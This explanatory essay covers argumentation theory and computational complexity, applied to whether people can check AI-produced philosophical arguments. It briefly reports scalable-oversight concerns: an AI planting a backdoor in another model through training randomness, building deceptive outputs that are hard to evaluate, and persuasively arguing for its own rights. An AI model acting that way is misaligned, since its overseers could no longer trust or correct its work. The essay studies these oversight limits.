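# How hard it is to verify AI-generated philosophical arguments: what the complexity of argumentation shows

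## Argument graphs, acceptance and computational complexity

Formal argumentation theory, a branch of artificial intelligence and logic, studies how arguments conflict and which of them a reasoner can accept together. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Since the 1990s, researchers have used complexity theory to classify the problems studied in argumentation theory. When an AI system presents an argument that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, for example, or that no computer program could be conscious, a person, or a second program working on that person's behalf, must decide whether to accept it. The complexity results bear on how much work that decision takes and whether it takes less work than producing the argument.

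In many subjects, a judge can test a conclusion without relying on the argument for it. A chemist who doubts that a compound causes cancer can run a study, and a mathematician who doubts a theorem can ask for a proof and check it line by line. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, use the term "conceptual" for questions where this isn't possible. Roughly, a conceptual question has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Free will, consciousness and most of ethics qualify. Whether a fast method for factoring large numbers exists may be a hard question, but it isn't conceptual, because a proof would settle it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In the study of voting, for example, whether a list of axioms is consistent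 is a mathematical question, while whether those axioms capture what people mean by a fair vote is a conceptual one.

On a conceptual question, then, the judge can rely on little except the arguments and how they bear on one another, which is what an argument graph records.

### Attack and defence

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the field its standard model of a debate. The paper starts from an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best, and a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker complains that their governments cannot negotiate because the second speaker's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. Neither has won until the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding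 recognition. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has had the last word. The analysis ignores whether the charge is true and considers only that it attacks the reply and that nothing attacks it.

An argument graph, or "abstract argumentation framework" in the literature, consists of a set of arguments and a relation saying which attacks which. Each argument is represented only as a point, without its premises, wording or plausibility. A later article that reuses Dung's title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, shows the drawback and the appeal of this by drawing the same four-point graph for short debates about vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice between two drugs. Any verdict that depends only on the graph must be the same for all of these debates.

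A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument *a* if, for every argument that attacks *a*, some member of S attacks that attacker. An argument can help defend itself by attacking its attackers. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. An admissible set is therefore a defensible position, in the sense that someone who holds it can answer every objection to it in the graph without contradicting themselves. Admissibility is a weak requirement, and even the empty set meets it, because it has no members to conflict or to defend.

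### The experience machine as a graph

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, makes a convenient small debate. The machine would give its user a lifetime of whatever pleasant experiences the user likes, and from the inside they would feel entirely real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have used that refusal against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Take six arguments:

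- *h*: pleasure is the only good.
- *m*: we would refuse the experience machine, so pleasure is not the only good.
- *b*: the refusal is status quo bias, a mere preference for the life one already has.
- *r*: the refusal survives when neither option is the status quo.
- *u*: intuitions about far-fetched cases are no evidence.
- *v*: ethics cannot do without such intuitions.

The attacks are these: *m* attacks *h*; *b* and *u* both attack *m*; *r* attacks *b*; and *u* and *v* attack each other.

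These attacks are stipulated, and a philosopher could dispute several of them. The argument *m* directly contradicts *h*. Someone who makes argument *b*, however, accepts that people would refuse and disputes only the step from their refusal to a conclusion about value, so somebody has to judge whether that step fails. In a real debate somebody would also object to *r*, the one argument here that an experiment could test. The graph contains no such objection, so nothing in it attacks *r*.

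Start with what the most cautious reader can accept. Dung's procedure is to accept every argument that has no attacker, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until a round adds nothing. In the first round only *r* qualifies, because each of the other five has at least one attacker. For the second round, ask what *r* defends. It attacks *b*, which is one of the two attackers of *m*, but it does nothing about *u*, so *m* stays out. It does not attack *m*, so it is no help to *h*. It has no bearing on the standoff between *u* and *v*. The second round adds nothing and the procedure stops at {*r*}. This set is the grounded extension, and every argument graph has exactly one. ("Extension" is the field's word for a set that counts as an acceptable position, and a "semantics" is a rule that says which sets count.)

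A bolder reader may want the fullest positions that someone could defend. No admissible set contains *b*, because *r* attacks *b* and nothing attacks *r*. To defend *h*, the hedonist must answer its only attacker, *m*. Only *b* and *u* attack *m*, and *b* is unavailable, so any admissible set that contains *h* must also contain *u*. To defend *m*, the critic of hedonism needs *r* to answer *b* and *v* to answer *u*. Since *u* and *v* attack each other, no admissible set contains both. The fullest defensible positions are therefore {*r*, *u*, *h*} and {*r*, *v*, *m*}.

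The sets {*r*, *u*, *h*} and {*r*, *v*, *m*} are both preferred extensions, meaning admissible sets to which nothing can be added without losing admissibility. They are also stable extensions, a stronger property that requires a conflict-free set to attack every argument outside it. Both sets attack *b* through *r*. The first also attacks *m* and *v* through *u*, and the second also attacks *u* through *v* and *h* through *m*.

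Six arguments have 64 subsets. Of these, 22 are conflict-free and nine are admissible, and the stricter definitions cut the number down further.

| Kind of set | What it requires | In the experience-machine graph |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | Conflict-free, and defends all its members | Nine sets, among them the empty set and {*u*, *h*} |
| Complete extension | Admissible, and contains every argument it defends | {*r*}, {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} |
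| Grounded extension | The smallest complete extension | {*r*} |
| Preferred extension | A largest possible admissible set | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} |
| Stable extension | Conflict-free, and attacks everything outside it | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} |

A complete extension is the position of someone who accepts everything they can defend. The set {*r*, *u*} is admissible but not complete, because someone who holds *u* has answered the only objection to *h* and has no reason within the graph to leave *h* out.

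The preferred and stable extensions coincide here, but they can differ. Dung proved that every stable extension is preferred and that every graph has at least one preferred extension, since the empty set is admissible and every admissible set is contained in a preferred one. But a graph may have no stable extension. The smallest example is a graph with one argument that attacks itself, such as an argument for the conclusion that no argument should convince anybody. The graph's only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable because it does not attack the argument outside it.

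When a graph has several extensions, there are two standards for accepting a single argument. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, *r* is skeptically accepted; *h*, *m*, *u* and *v* are only credulously accepted; and *b* is not accepted in either sense. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that if a graph has no stable extension, every argument is trivially skeptically accepted under stable semantics, so some researchers also require that at least one stable extension exist.

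An argument can be skeptically accepted under preferred semantics without belonging to the grounded extension. In this graph *r* is the only argument that meets either standard, but adding two arguments makes the results differ. Suppose both *u* and *v* attack a new argument *w*, and only *w* attacks another new argument *x*. Whichever side of the dispute about intuitions a person takes, they reject *w* and accept *x*, so *x* belongs to every preferred extension. The grounded extension is still {*r*}, because the cautious procedure never accepts *u* or *v*, either of which would defend *x* against *w*.

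It sometimes helps to label arguments one by one. *Methods for solving reasoning problems in abstract argumentation* (Charwat, Dvořák and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which an argument is "in" if it belongs to the chosen set, "out" if an argument in that set attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise. For the grounded extension of the experience-machine graph, *r* is in, *b* is out and the other four are undecided. The cautious reader learns that the appeal to status quo bias fails, but nothing about pleasure. For the bolder reader, whether hedonism survives depends on *u* and *v*, a dispute about method, not pleasure. A judge who accepts *h* merely because a defensible position contains it would have to accept *m* by the same standard.

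### Certificates and complexity classes

Complexity theory mostly studies decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about some input. An example is "Does any admissible set in this graph contain *h*?" The input is the finished graph, and its size is the number of arguments, n. The complexity of the problem therefore doesn't include the work of reading a text, identifying its arguments and deciding which attacks which.

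The running time of a method is the largest number of steps it needs on any input of size n. By convention, a method is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the decision problems that have an efficient method. Computing the grounded extension is efficient because every round adds at least one argument or ends the procedure. A graph of 60 arguments therefore takes at most about 60 rounds, and each round is a pass over the list of attacks.

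Trying every set of arguments becomes impractical as the graph grows. Six arguments give 64 sets, but sixty give more than a billion billion, and a computer testing a billion sets per second would need 36 years to try them all. Checking whether a single set is admissible is quick, because a graph with 60 arguments has at most 3,600 attacks and two passes over them are enough.

The class NP captures this gap between finding and checking. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is some extra material, not much longer than the input, that an efficient checker can use to confirm the answer. If the answer is "no", nothing will pass the check. The set {*u*, *h*} is a certificate for the claim that some defensible position contains *h*. The checker confirms that neither argument attacks the other, that their attackers are *v* and *m*, and that *u* attacks both *v* and *m*. The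 check does not depend on how anyone found the set or how long the search took.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Facebook's parent company has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a program can check whether they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

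For problems in the class coNP, the "no" answers are the ones with short certificates. One example is the problem of deciding whether a claim such as "no admissible set contains *b*" is true. If the claim were false, a single admissible set containing *b* would show it. Since it is true, the checker needs a reason to believe that every set containing *b* is inadmissible. In the experience-machine graph, a short reason is that *r* attacks *b* and nothing attacks *r*. But membership in a class depends on every input, and no one knows a form of short certificate that covers all true claims of this kind, including those about large, tangled graphs. Most complexity theorists think there is none, and so that NP and coNP are different classes.

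Some questions combine an NP condition with a coNP condition, and the answer is "yes" when both hold. These problems form the class DP. One example is whether a graph has exactly one stable extension, which requires that it has at least one and that it has no second. A certificate can show that one exists, but in general no known short certificate can show that there is no second. If an AI presents a stable extension and says it is the only one, the extension helps the checker verify that one exists, but not that it is unique.

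Dvořák and Dunne describe the polynomial hierarchy, which extends beyond these classes, using the words "exists" and "for all". In an NP problem, the question is whether there exists a *y* that passes an efficient test. In a coNP problem, it is whether all *y* fail one. The second level of the hierarchy combines the two phrases. Σ₂ᴾ contains the questions of the form "does there exist a *y* such that for all *z* the pair passes the test?", and Π₂ᴾ contains those of the form "for all *y*, does there exist a *z* such that the pair passes the test?"

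The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose *y* and *z* can each be true or false, and the test is whether they differ. For every *y* there is a *z* that differs from it, namely the opposite value, but no single *y* differs from every *z*.

Certificates help much less at this level. For an exists-for-all question, someone can supply the right *y*, but the checker must still verify a claim about all *z*, which is itself a coNP problem. For a for-all-exists question, the natural certificate is a table that lists a good reply to each possible *y*. If *y* is one true-or-false choice, the table has two lines, and if *y* is 50 such choices, it has about a million billion. Whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is a for-all-exists question. Dvořák and Dunne note that methods that work reasonably well on NP and coNP problems may do worse in practice at the second level, citing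 the results of the first international competition between argumentation programs.

If the number of alternations may grow with the input, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A problem in PSPACE can be described as a game in which two players take turns, and the question is whether the first player can win whatever the second does. The obvious certificate is a complete strategy for the first player, which may be exponentially long because it must cover every line of play. PSPACE contains all the classes above, from P through the polynomial hierarchy.

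### Reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. A reduction from problem F to problem G is an efficient procedure that turns every input of F into an input of G with the same answer. Any fast method for G then also gives a fast method for F, so G is at least as hard as F, apart from the modest time the translation takes.

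Stable extensions make a good example, because Dung proved that a set is stable exactly when it consists of the arguments it does not attack. An argument is therefore in the set if and only if all its attackers are out. For the experience machine that gives one condition for each argument:

- *r* is in, since it has no attackers.
- *b* is in if and only if *r* is out.
- *m* is in if and only if *b* and *u* are both out.
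- *h* is in if and only if *m* is out.
- *u* is in if and only if *v* is out.
- *v* is in if and only if *u* is out.

If we read "in" as true and "out" as false, the list is a formula of propositional logic. The first two lines make *r* true and *b* false. Then *m* is true exactly when *u* is false, and *h* exactly when *u* is true. The formula's two solutions, one with *u* true and one with *v* true, are the two stable extensions found earlier. The same method works for any graph, and it reduces the problem of deciding whether a graph has a stable extension to the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true.

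A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, and researchers have since used reductions to prove that many thousands of other problems are too. The translation above, from graphs to formulas, shows only that finding stable extensions is no harder than SAT. Proving that a graph problem is hard requires a translation in the opposite direction, from formulas to graphs. Dvořák and Dunne present one that can be used, with small changes, to prove most of the hardness results in the field.

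### What a hardness result claims

A particular debate can be easy to assess even when the general problem is NP-complete. The experience-machine debate, for example, takes a few minutes by hand. Hardness in this sense concerns how the work grows on the worst inputs of each size, and those inputs may look nothing like the disputes that philosophers have. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow observes that good tools now solve or approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems. He treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, where an older generation would have given up. Argumentation researchers similarly translate their graphs into formulas, as above, and give them to programs that others have spent decades making fast.

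NP-completeness results are theorems, but it is only conjectured that NP-complete problems have no efficient method (P ≠ NP) and that each level of the polynomial hierarchy is harder than the one below. If P equalled NP, the entire hierarchy would collapse into P, and the distinctions drawn above between NP, coNP, DP and the second level would vanish.

Many researchers had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that the time needed for 3-SAT, a restricted but still NP-complete form of SAT, grows exponentially in the number of variables. In late 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. The new method's running time is still enormous, but its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the number of variables. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. P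 ≠ NP could still be true, since a running time can be less than exponential and still outgrow every polynomial. The refutation also makes no practical difference to solving actual formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

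A contrasting result came a month later. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about circuits that add and multiply, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. He also warns in Computational Complexity that the mathematical answer and the practical one could differ. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, or the two might be distinct while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the cases people care about.

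## The claim that judging an argument is easier than producing it

Many proposals for supervising capable AI systems assume that checking an AI's work takes less effort than doing it, much as checking a certificate for an NP problem takes less effort than finding one. The usual slogan is "evaluation is easier than generation", or "verification is easier than generation". Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, explains the appeal: an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided somebody can identify the other 10%. Applied to arguments, the reasoning goes like this:

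1. Many tasks resemble NP problems, in that solutions are cheaper to check than to find.
2. Producing a good argument is one of these tasks.
3. So people can oversee AIs that argue better than they do, by judging the arguments.

### Whether checking is easier in general

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Leike, who was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, hoped that AIs could do most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, there is a large class of formal problems for which checking a solution is easier than finding one. Everyday life seems to offer more examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a game they could not play well and shoppers who can compare smartphones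 they could not build. Academic research is notoriously difficult to evaluate, but even there Leike saw a useful signal, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. By Leike's estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

The baseline for that figure is 62.5%, the share of papers on which two committees would agree if each accepted a random quarter. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may be a poor one. Leike draws the modest conclusion that judging is easier than producing at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

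He also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is one's signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When he used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them.

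In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the claim rests on a selection effect. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy. His counterexample from outside NP is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano to a single difference, and his best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy.

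However, the halting example compares two different tasks. The programmer can pick any program that halts, while the judge must be able to handle every possible program. The programmer could also help by giving the judge a certificate. The newsletter Computer Things notes that "it halts in N steps" is one, because a checker can run the program for N steps and see whether it halts, though N may be too large for anyone to finish. The difficulty of checking a claim about factoring also depends on what the producer provides. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. So if an AI produces a number that large and says it has exactly two prime factors, a judge can easily check the claim when given the factors, but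 has practically no hope of checking it from the number alone.

Judges can also refuse work they can't assess. One commenter on Wentworth's post compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall", but the judge can ask for a taller pile. This works well when clear successes exist. A judge who sent back every argument about free will or consciousness that might contain a hidden flaw could end up accepting nothing.

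Another commenter replied that borderline cases are the wrong thing to worry about if an adversary is searching for cases that will fool the judge. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure, because an attacker needs only one hole, so the verifier has to rule out all of them. The answer was that a correct report of a hole is usually easy to confirm, and that AIs could supply such reports. That seems right, but a hole is only a certificate that the software is insecure. Finding and fixing holes, however many, doesn't produce a certificate that none remain.

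Even if every reasoner finds judging arguments easier than producing them, a person may be unable to judge the work of a much better reasoner, just as a beginner may be unable to follow an expert's proof. The claim that people can oversee AI therefore needs a separate defence. Leike claims only that easier evaluation gives people with AI assistance an advantage over "similarly smart" AIs. He cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unassisted, on a task that was not hard for humans. He also warns that outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, an AI could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness in that model's training, and an evaluator who didn't know of this method would miss it.

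### Whether philosophical arguments fit the pattern

Leike was less optimistic about philosophy. *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* links to his essay from LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, asked whether Leike's plan would require automating philosophy too. Leike answered that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder, and that he wasn't sure it was always easier than generation. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that looked very persuasive and was very difficult to refute, but found it harder to imagine a false claim about mathematics or data that was as persuasive and as difficult to refute. Still, he doubted that preventing the most serious risks required solving many new philosophical problems, and he thought some questions, such as which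 beings matter morally, could wait.

Dai replied that even a short list could be a big problem. For instance, AIs may soon argue persuasively that they deserve legal rights, and people will have to respond somehow. Dai was particularly concerned that AI philosophy might appear to work well while people were accepting persuasive but wrong arguments.

The two also disagreed about what would happen if judging were *not* easier. Leike thought that a person who found a good alignment proposal would struggle to convince anyone else. Dai expected the opposite problem, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Someone defending the slogan answered that recognising a good cipher is easier than generating one, and that recognising an attack is easier than coming up with one. Dai guessed in reply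 that designing AES, a cipher used worldwide, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent on learning to recognise a good cipher, for example by discovering the attacks that it must withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. It came out of a public competition, and Bernstein (2024) reports in *Cryptographic competitions* that competitions are widely viewed as the safest way to choose a cipher.

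Whether judging a cipher is easier than designing one depends partly on how we count the effort spent studying attacks. That effort was large, but designers needed the results as much as judges did, and the same results help with judging every later cipher. If philosophy is like cryptography, most of the work of judging arguments lies in learning what a good argument looks like, and philosophers haven't finished learning that.

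A more recent case provides evidence both for and against the claim. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude found a serious weakness in it in July 2026. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the attack extended well-known tools and involved no fundamentally new mathematics. So the reviewers had the means to find the flaw and still missed it. Once the attack existed, though, anybody could confirm it by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovered the keys.

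Counterexamples play a similar role in philosophy. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Although the view had attracted many philosophers, a reader can follow either case in minutes. But no program can confirm that the cases succeed. The reader has to share the intuition that the person in the story lacks knowledge. Someone who accepts *u*, the argument from the experience-machine debate that intuitions about far-fetched cases are no evidence, may dismiss that intuition.

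In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends letting formal verification software, such as the proof checker Lean, check the answer while people check the question. Dai had earlier argued that formalising an argument doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about. Another LessWrong exchange illustrates the same difficulty with the problem of choosing the fridge that best serves one's long-term values. Nobody can write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. One commenter concluded that this problem isn't hard in the sense of complexity theory, because it isn't yet a computational problem. A philosophical question isn't one either until somebody has decided which arguments there are and which of them attack which.

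### The comparison with chess

Even when a question is precise, checking an answer can be as hard as finding one. In a LessWrong discussion of whether philosophy is exceptional, a commenter observed that "Is this chess move best?" is no easier than "What's the best chess move?" The claim concerns chess generalised to boards of any size. Deciding whether White can force a win is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and provably has no efficient method. The two questions are about equally hard because a position has a limited number of legal moves, a few dozen on an ordinary board. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a given move was best could find the best move by testing them all.

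The commenter suggested that philosophy might be similar. An argument may be good only if every counterargument has an answer that survives every further counterargument, and so on. Judging the argument would then require exploring the whole tree of possible replies.

The comparison partly fails because nobody can list all the arguments someone might give for a conclusion, so someone who could judge arguments quickly couldn't necessarily produce them quickly. Judging could be easier than producing and still be far too hard for anyone to do. The analogy also assumes that the replies aren't all known in advance. When an argument graph lists them, questions that alternate between arguments and replies can be much easier to answer.

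Another participant was unconvinced for a different reason, arguing that a player who can justify a move only by having tried all the others hasn't learned anything that generalises. Useful knowledge, this participant said, is nearly always far easier to confirm than to acquire, and a philosophy that still consisted of endless arguments and counterarguments would be no basis for decisions. When someone offered pictures of Neptune's moons as a counterexample, since taking them again would require another space probe, the participant replied that telescopes and physical predictions can confirm the same facts more easily.

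The reply was that people trust a probe because it cannot fool them. An AI that reports on distant moons might be mistaken or have an ulterior motive.

Independent evidence is the natural protection against a deceptive source. There is plenty of it about Neptune, but on a conceptual question there is little to consult except more arguments, and some of those may come from the same AI.

### Four different questions

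Much of this disagreement comes from applying the same claim to four different tasks. To compare the tasks, suppose both sides have agreed on a graph of 60 arguments about ethics, including which arguments attack which.

The claim holds best for checking a proposed position. If an AI presents 20 of the arguments as a defensible position, the judge only has to check that the set is admissible. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, even if the AI needed a very long search to find the set.

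If the AI says only that some defensible position contains hedonism, and doesn't give the position, the judge has nothing to check and must solve the problem from scratch. Judging the answer then takes as much work as producing it. Follow-up questions can help. The judge first asks whether some defensible position contains both hedonism and a second argument, and keeps the second argument if the AI says yes. The judge then asks about each remaining argument in the graph, together with hedonism and the arguments already kept. If all the answers are true, hedonism and the kept arguments form a defensible position, which the judge can easily check.

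When the AI supplies a certificate, the judge's work depends on which answer is correct. Suppose two AIs disagree about whether anyone can defend hedonism in this graph. If someone can, the AI that says so can settle the matter by presenting a position that does. If no one can, the other AI is right, but its claim is of the coNP kind and it may have nothing comparable to present. It can refute each position its opponent proposes, but the opponent can always propose another.

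Checking that an answer is the best one can be hard even when the judge already has the answer. Suppose four arguments form a ring: *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *d* and *d* attacks *a*. An AI claims that nobody can defend any of them, so the largest defensible position is the empty set. This is false, because *a* and *c* defend each other, as do *b* and *d*. But a judge who tries the arguments one at a time will miss this, since none of them attacks its own attacker. The judge has to consider groups too, and 60 arguments form far too many groups to try them all. A larger defensible position would quickly prove the AI wrong, but if the AI is right, the judge may have to repeat the whole search to be sure. Someone who asks an AI for the strongest objection to hedonism, or the most defensible theory of consciousness, is also asking for a best answer, and has to compare what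 the AI offers with alternatives that nobody has put forward.

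## Showing that a position can be defended

Suppose a debate contains 40 arguments and an AI says that somebody could defend hedonism in it. This is a claim of credulous acceptance, which means that at least one extension contains the argument. Forty arguments have about 1.1 trillion subsets, and half of them contain hedonism. Once the AI names one of those subsets, the judge can check that it is admissible using only the attack table, a grid of 40 rows and 40 columns that records which argument attacks which. The judge reads each of the table's 1,600 entries at most once.

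Credulous acceptance under admissible semantics is therefore in NP. Stable and complete extensions are just as quick to check, so credulous acceptance under those semantics is in NP too. The problem is also NP-hard under all three, so no efficient method for finding such positions exists unless P = NP.

### A formula turned into a debate

The proof of hardness turns logical formulas into debates. Dvořák and Dunne illustrate it with a formula φ that has four variables, each true or false, and three clauses that must all hold:

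- *c₁*: *y₁* or *y₂* or *y₃*
- *c₂*: not-*y₂* or not-*y₃* or not-*y₄*
- *c₃*: not-*y₁* or not-*y₂* or *y₄*

The debate has 12 arguments. Each of the four variables has two arguments, one that it is true and one that it is false, and these attack each other. Each of the three clauses has one argument, that the clause fails. The last argument, φ, is that the whole formula is true, and all three clause arguments attack it. Each argument about a variable also attacks the clause arguments that it refutes. For example, *y₁* attacks *c₁*, because if *y₁* is true then the first clause holds.

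The set {φ, *y₁*, not-*y₂*} is a defence of φ. None of its members attacks another. Of the three objections to φ, *y₁* answers *c₁*, and not-*y₂* answers both *c₂* and *c₃*. The only attacker of *y₁* is not-*y₁*, which *y₁* attacks in return. Likewise, the only attacker of not-*y₂* is *y₂*, which not-*y₂* attacks in return. The set doesn't include *y₃*, *y₄* or their negations, since φ is true whenever *y₁* is true and *y₂* is false, whatever the values of *y₃* and *y₄*.

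The translation works for any formula of this form. Only arguments about variables attack clause arguments, so an admissible set that contains φ must include, for each clause, an argument that makes it true. The set can't include both a variable and its negation, because they attack each other, so it describes a way to make the formula true. Conversely, if some assignment satisfies the formula, then φ and the arguments that state the assignment together attack all the clause arguments and all the rejected claims about variables. They therefore form a stable extension, and every stable extension is also preferred, complete and admissible. So φ is credulously accepted under all four semantics if the formula can be satisfied, and under none of them otherwise, which proves that deciding credulous acceptance is NP-hard under each.

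Answering any single objection to φ is trivial, but the answers have to be consistent with each other. Someone who answers *c₁* with *y₂* can no longer answer *c₂* or *c₃* with not-*y₂*. Similarly, a philosopher's reply to one objection can commit them to something that undermines their reply to another. In this example, ten of the 16 possible assignments work, so almost any attempt succeeds quickly. With 40 variables, there are over a trillion assignments, and there may be only one that works.

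Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP, which would rule out a shortcut, at 96%. He lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% when Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it a point after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. Since the hypothesis is false, we can't assume that finding a position takes exponential time, but it could still take far longer than checking one.

### Stricter standards for a position

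A judge might want a preferred extension, which is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. This is hard to confirm. If the AI presents 12 of the 40 arguments, about 268 million larger sets contain them, and the judge has to be sure that none is admissible. Checking that a set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete.

Yet deciding whether some preferred extension contains an argument is only NP-complete. Every admissible set is part of a preferred extension, so the judge can check that a set containing the argument is admissible and skip the harder check that the set is maximal. In the experience-machine graph, the admissible set {*u*, *h*} is enough to prove that a preferred extension contains *h*. The judge doesn't need to see the full extension, {*r*, *u*, *h*}.

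This shortcut fails under semi-stable semantics, which favours positions that leave as little as possible undecided. The range of a set consists of its members and everything they attack. A semi-stable extension is an admissible set whose range is not a proper subset of any other admissible set's range. Dvořák and Woltran (2014), in *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics*, give an example with five arguments. Both *a* and *c* attack *b*, *c* and *d* attack each other, *d* attacks *e*, and *e* attacks itself. The set {*c*} is admissible and grows into the preferred extension {*a*, *c*}, which leaves *e* undecided. But {*a*, *d*} attacks everything outside itself, so it is the only semi-stable extension, and it doesn't contain *c*. Presenting {*c*} therefore shows that *c* can be defended, but not that a semi-stable extension contains it, because widening the range may require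 dropping *c*.

Stage semantics also requires the widest range, but among all conflict-free sets, admissible or not. Under both semantics, credulous acceptance is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the exists-for-all class. A judge given a candidate set must still check that no other eligible set has a wider range, which can be hard even when the candidate has only one member. Dvořák and Woltran show how to turn a formula into a graph where one particular argument, alone, forms a stage extension exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. To verify that one-member set, the judge has to establish that no assignment satisfies the formula.

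Under grounded semantics, by contrast, the judge gains little from the AI's help, because the judge can compute the grounded extension efficiently and checking a proposed one takes about as much work. Both problems are complete for P, which suggests that the work is hard to split among many computers. This difficulty matters for enormous graphs but not for a graph of 40 arguments.

Dvořák and Dunne give the complexity of both tasks for each semantics:

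| Semantics | Checking a proposed extension | Deciding whether any extension contains a given argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Admissible, complete, stable | Efficient, and needs very little memory | NP-complete |
| Preferred | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Semi-stable, stage | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

So an AI's help is most useful under admissible, complete, preferred and stable semantics, where a reader can always check a defence without a long search, even if finding it took one.

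### Showing that nobody can defend it

Now suppose the AI says that no position in the debate defends hedonism. Deciding claims of this kind is coNP-complete, so if NP ≠ coNP (a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP), some true ones have no short certificate. Programs can produce proofs that an argument is rejected, but Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020), in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, point out that these proofs can be exponentially large and don't directly show why the argument fails.

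Researchers have therefore looked for small explanations. In *Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation*, Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran look for a part of the graph that is enough to make the argument indefensible, whatever other parts are added back. In their first example, *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *d*, which leaves *d* indefensible. The explanation needs both *a* and *c*, because if it contained only *c*, adding *b* back would defend *d* by attacking *c*. Including *a* prevents this because *a* defeats *b*.

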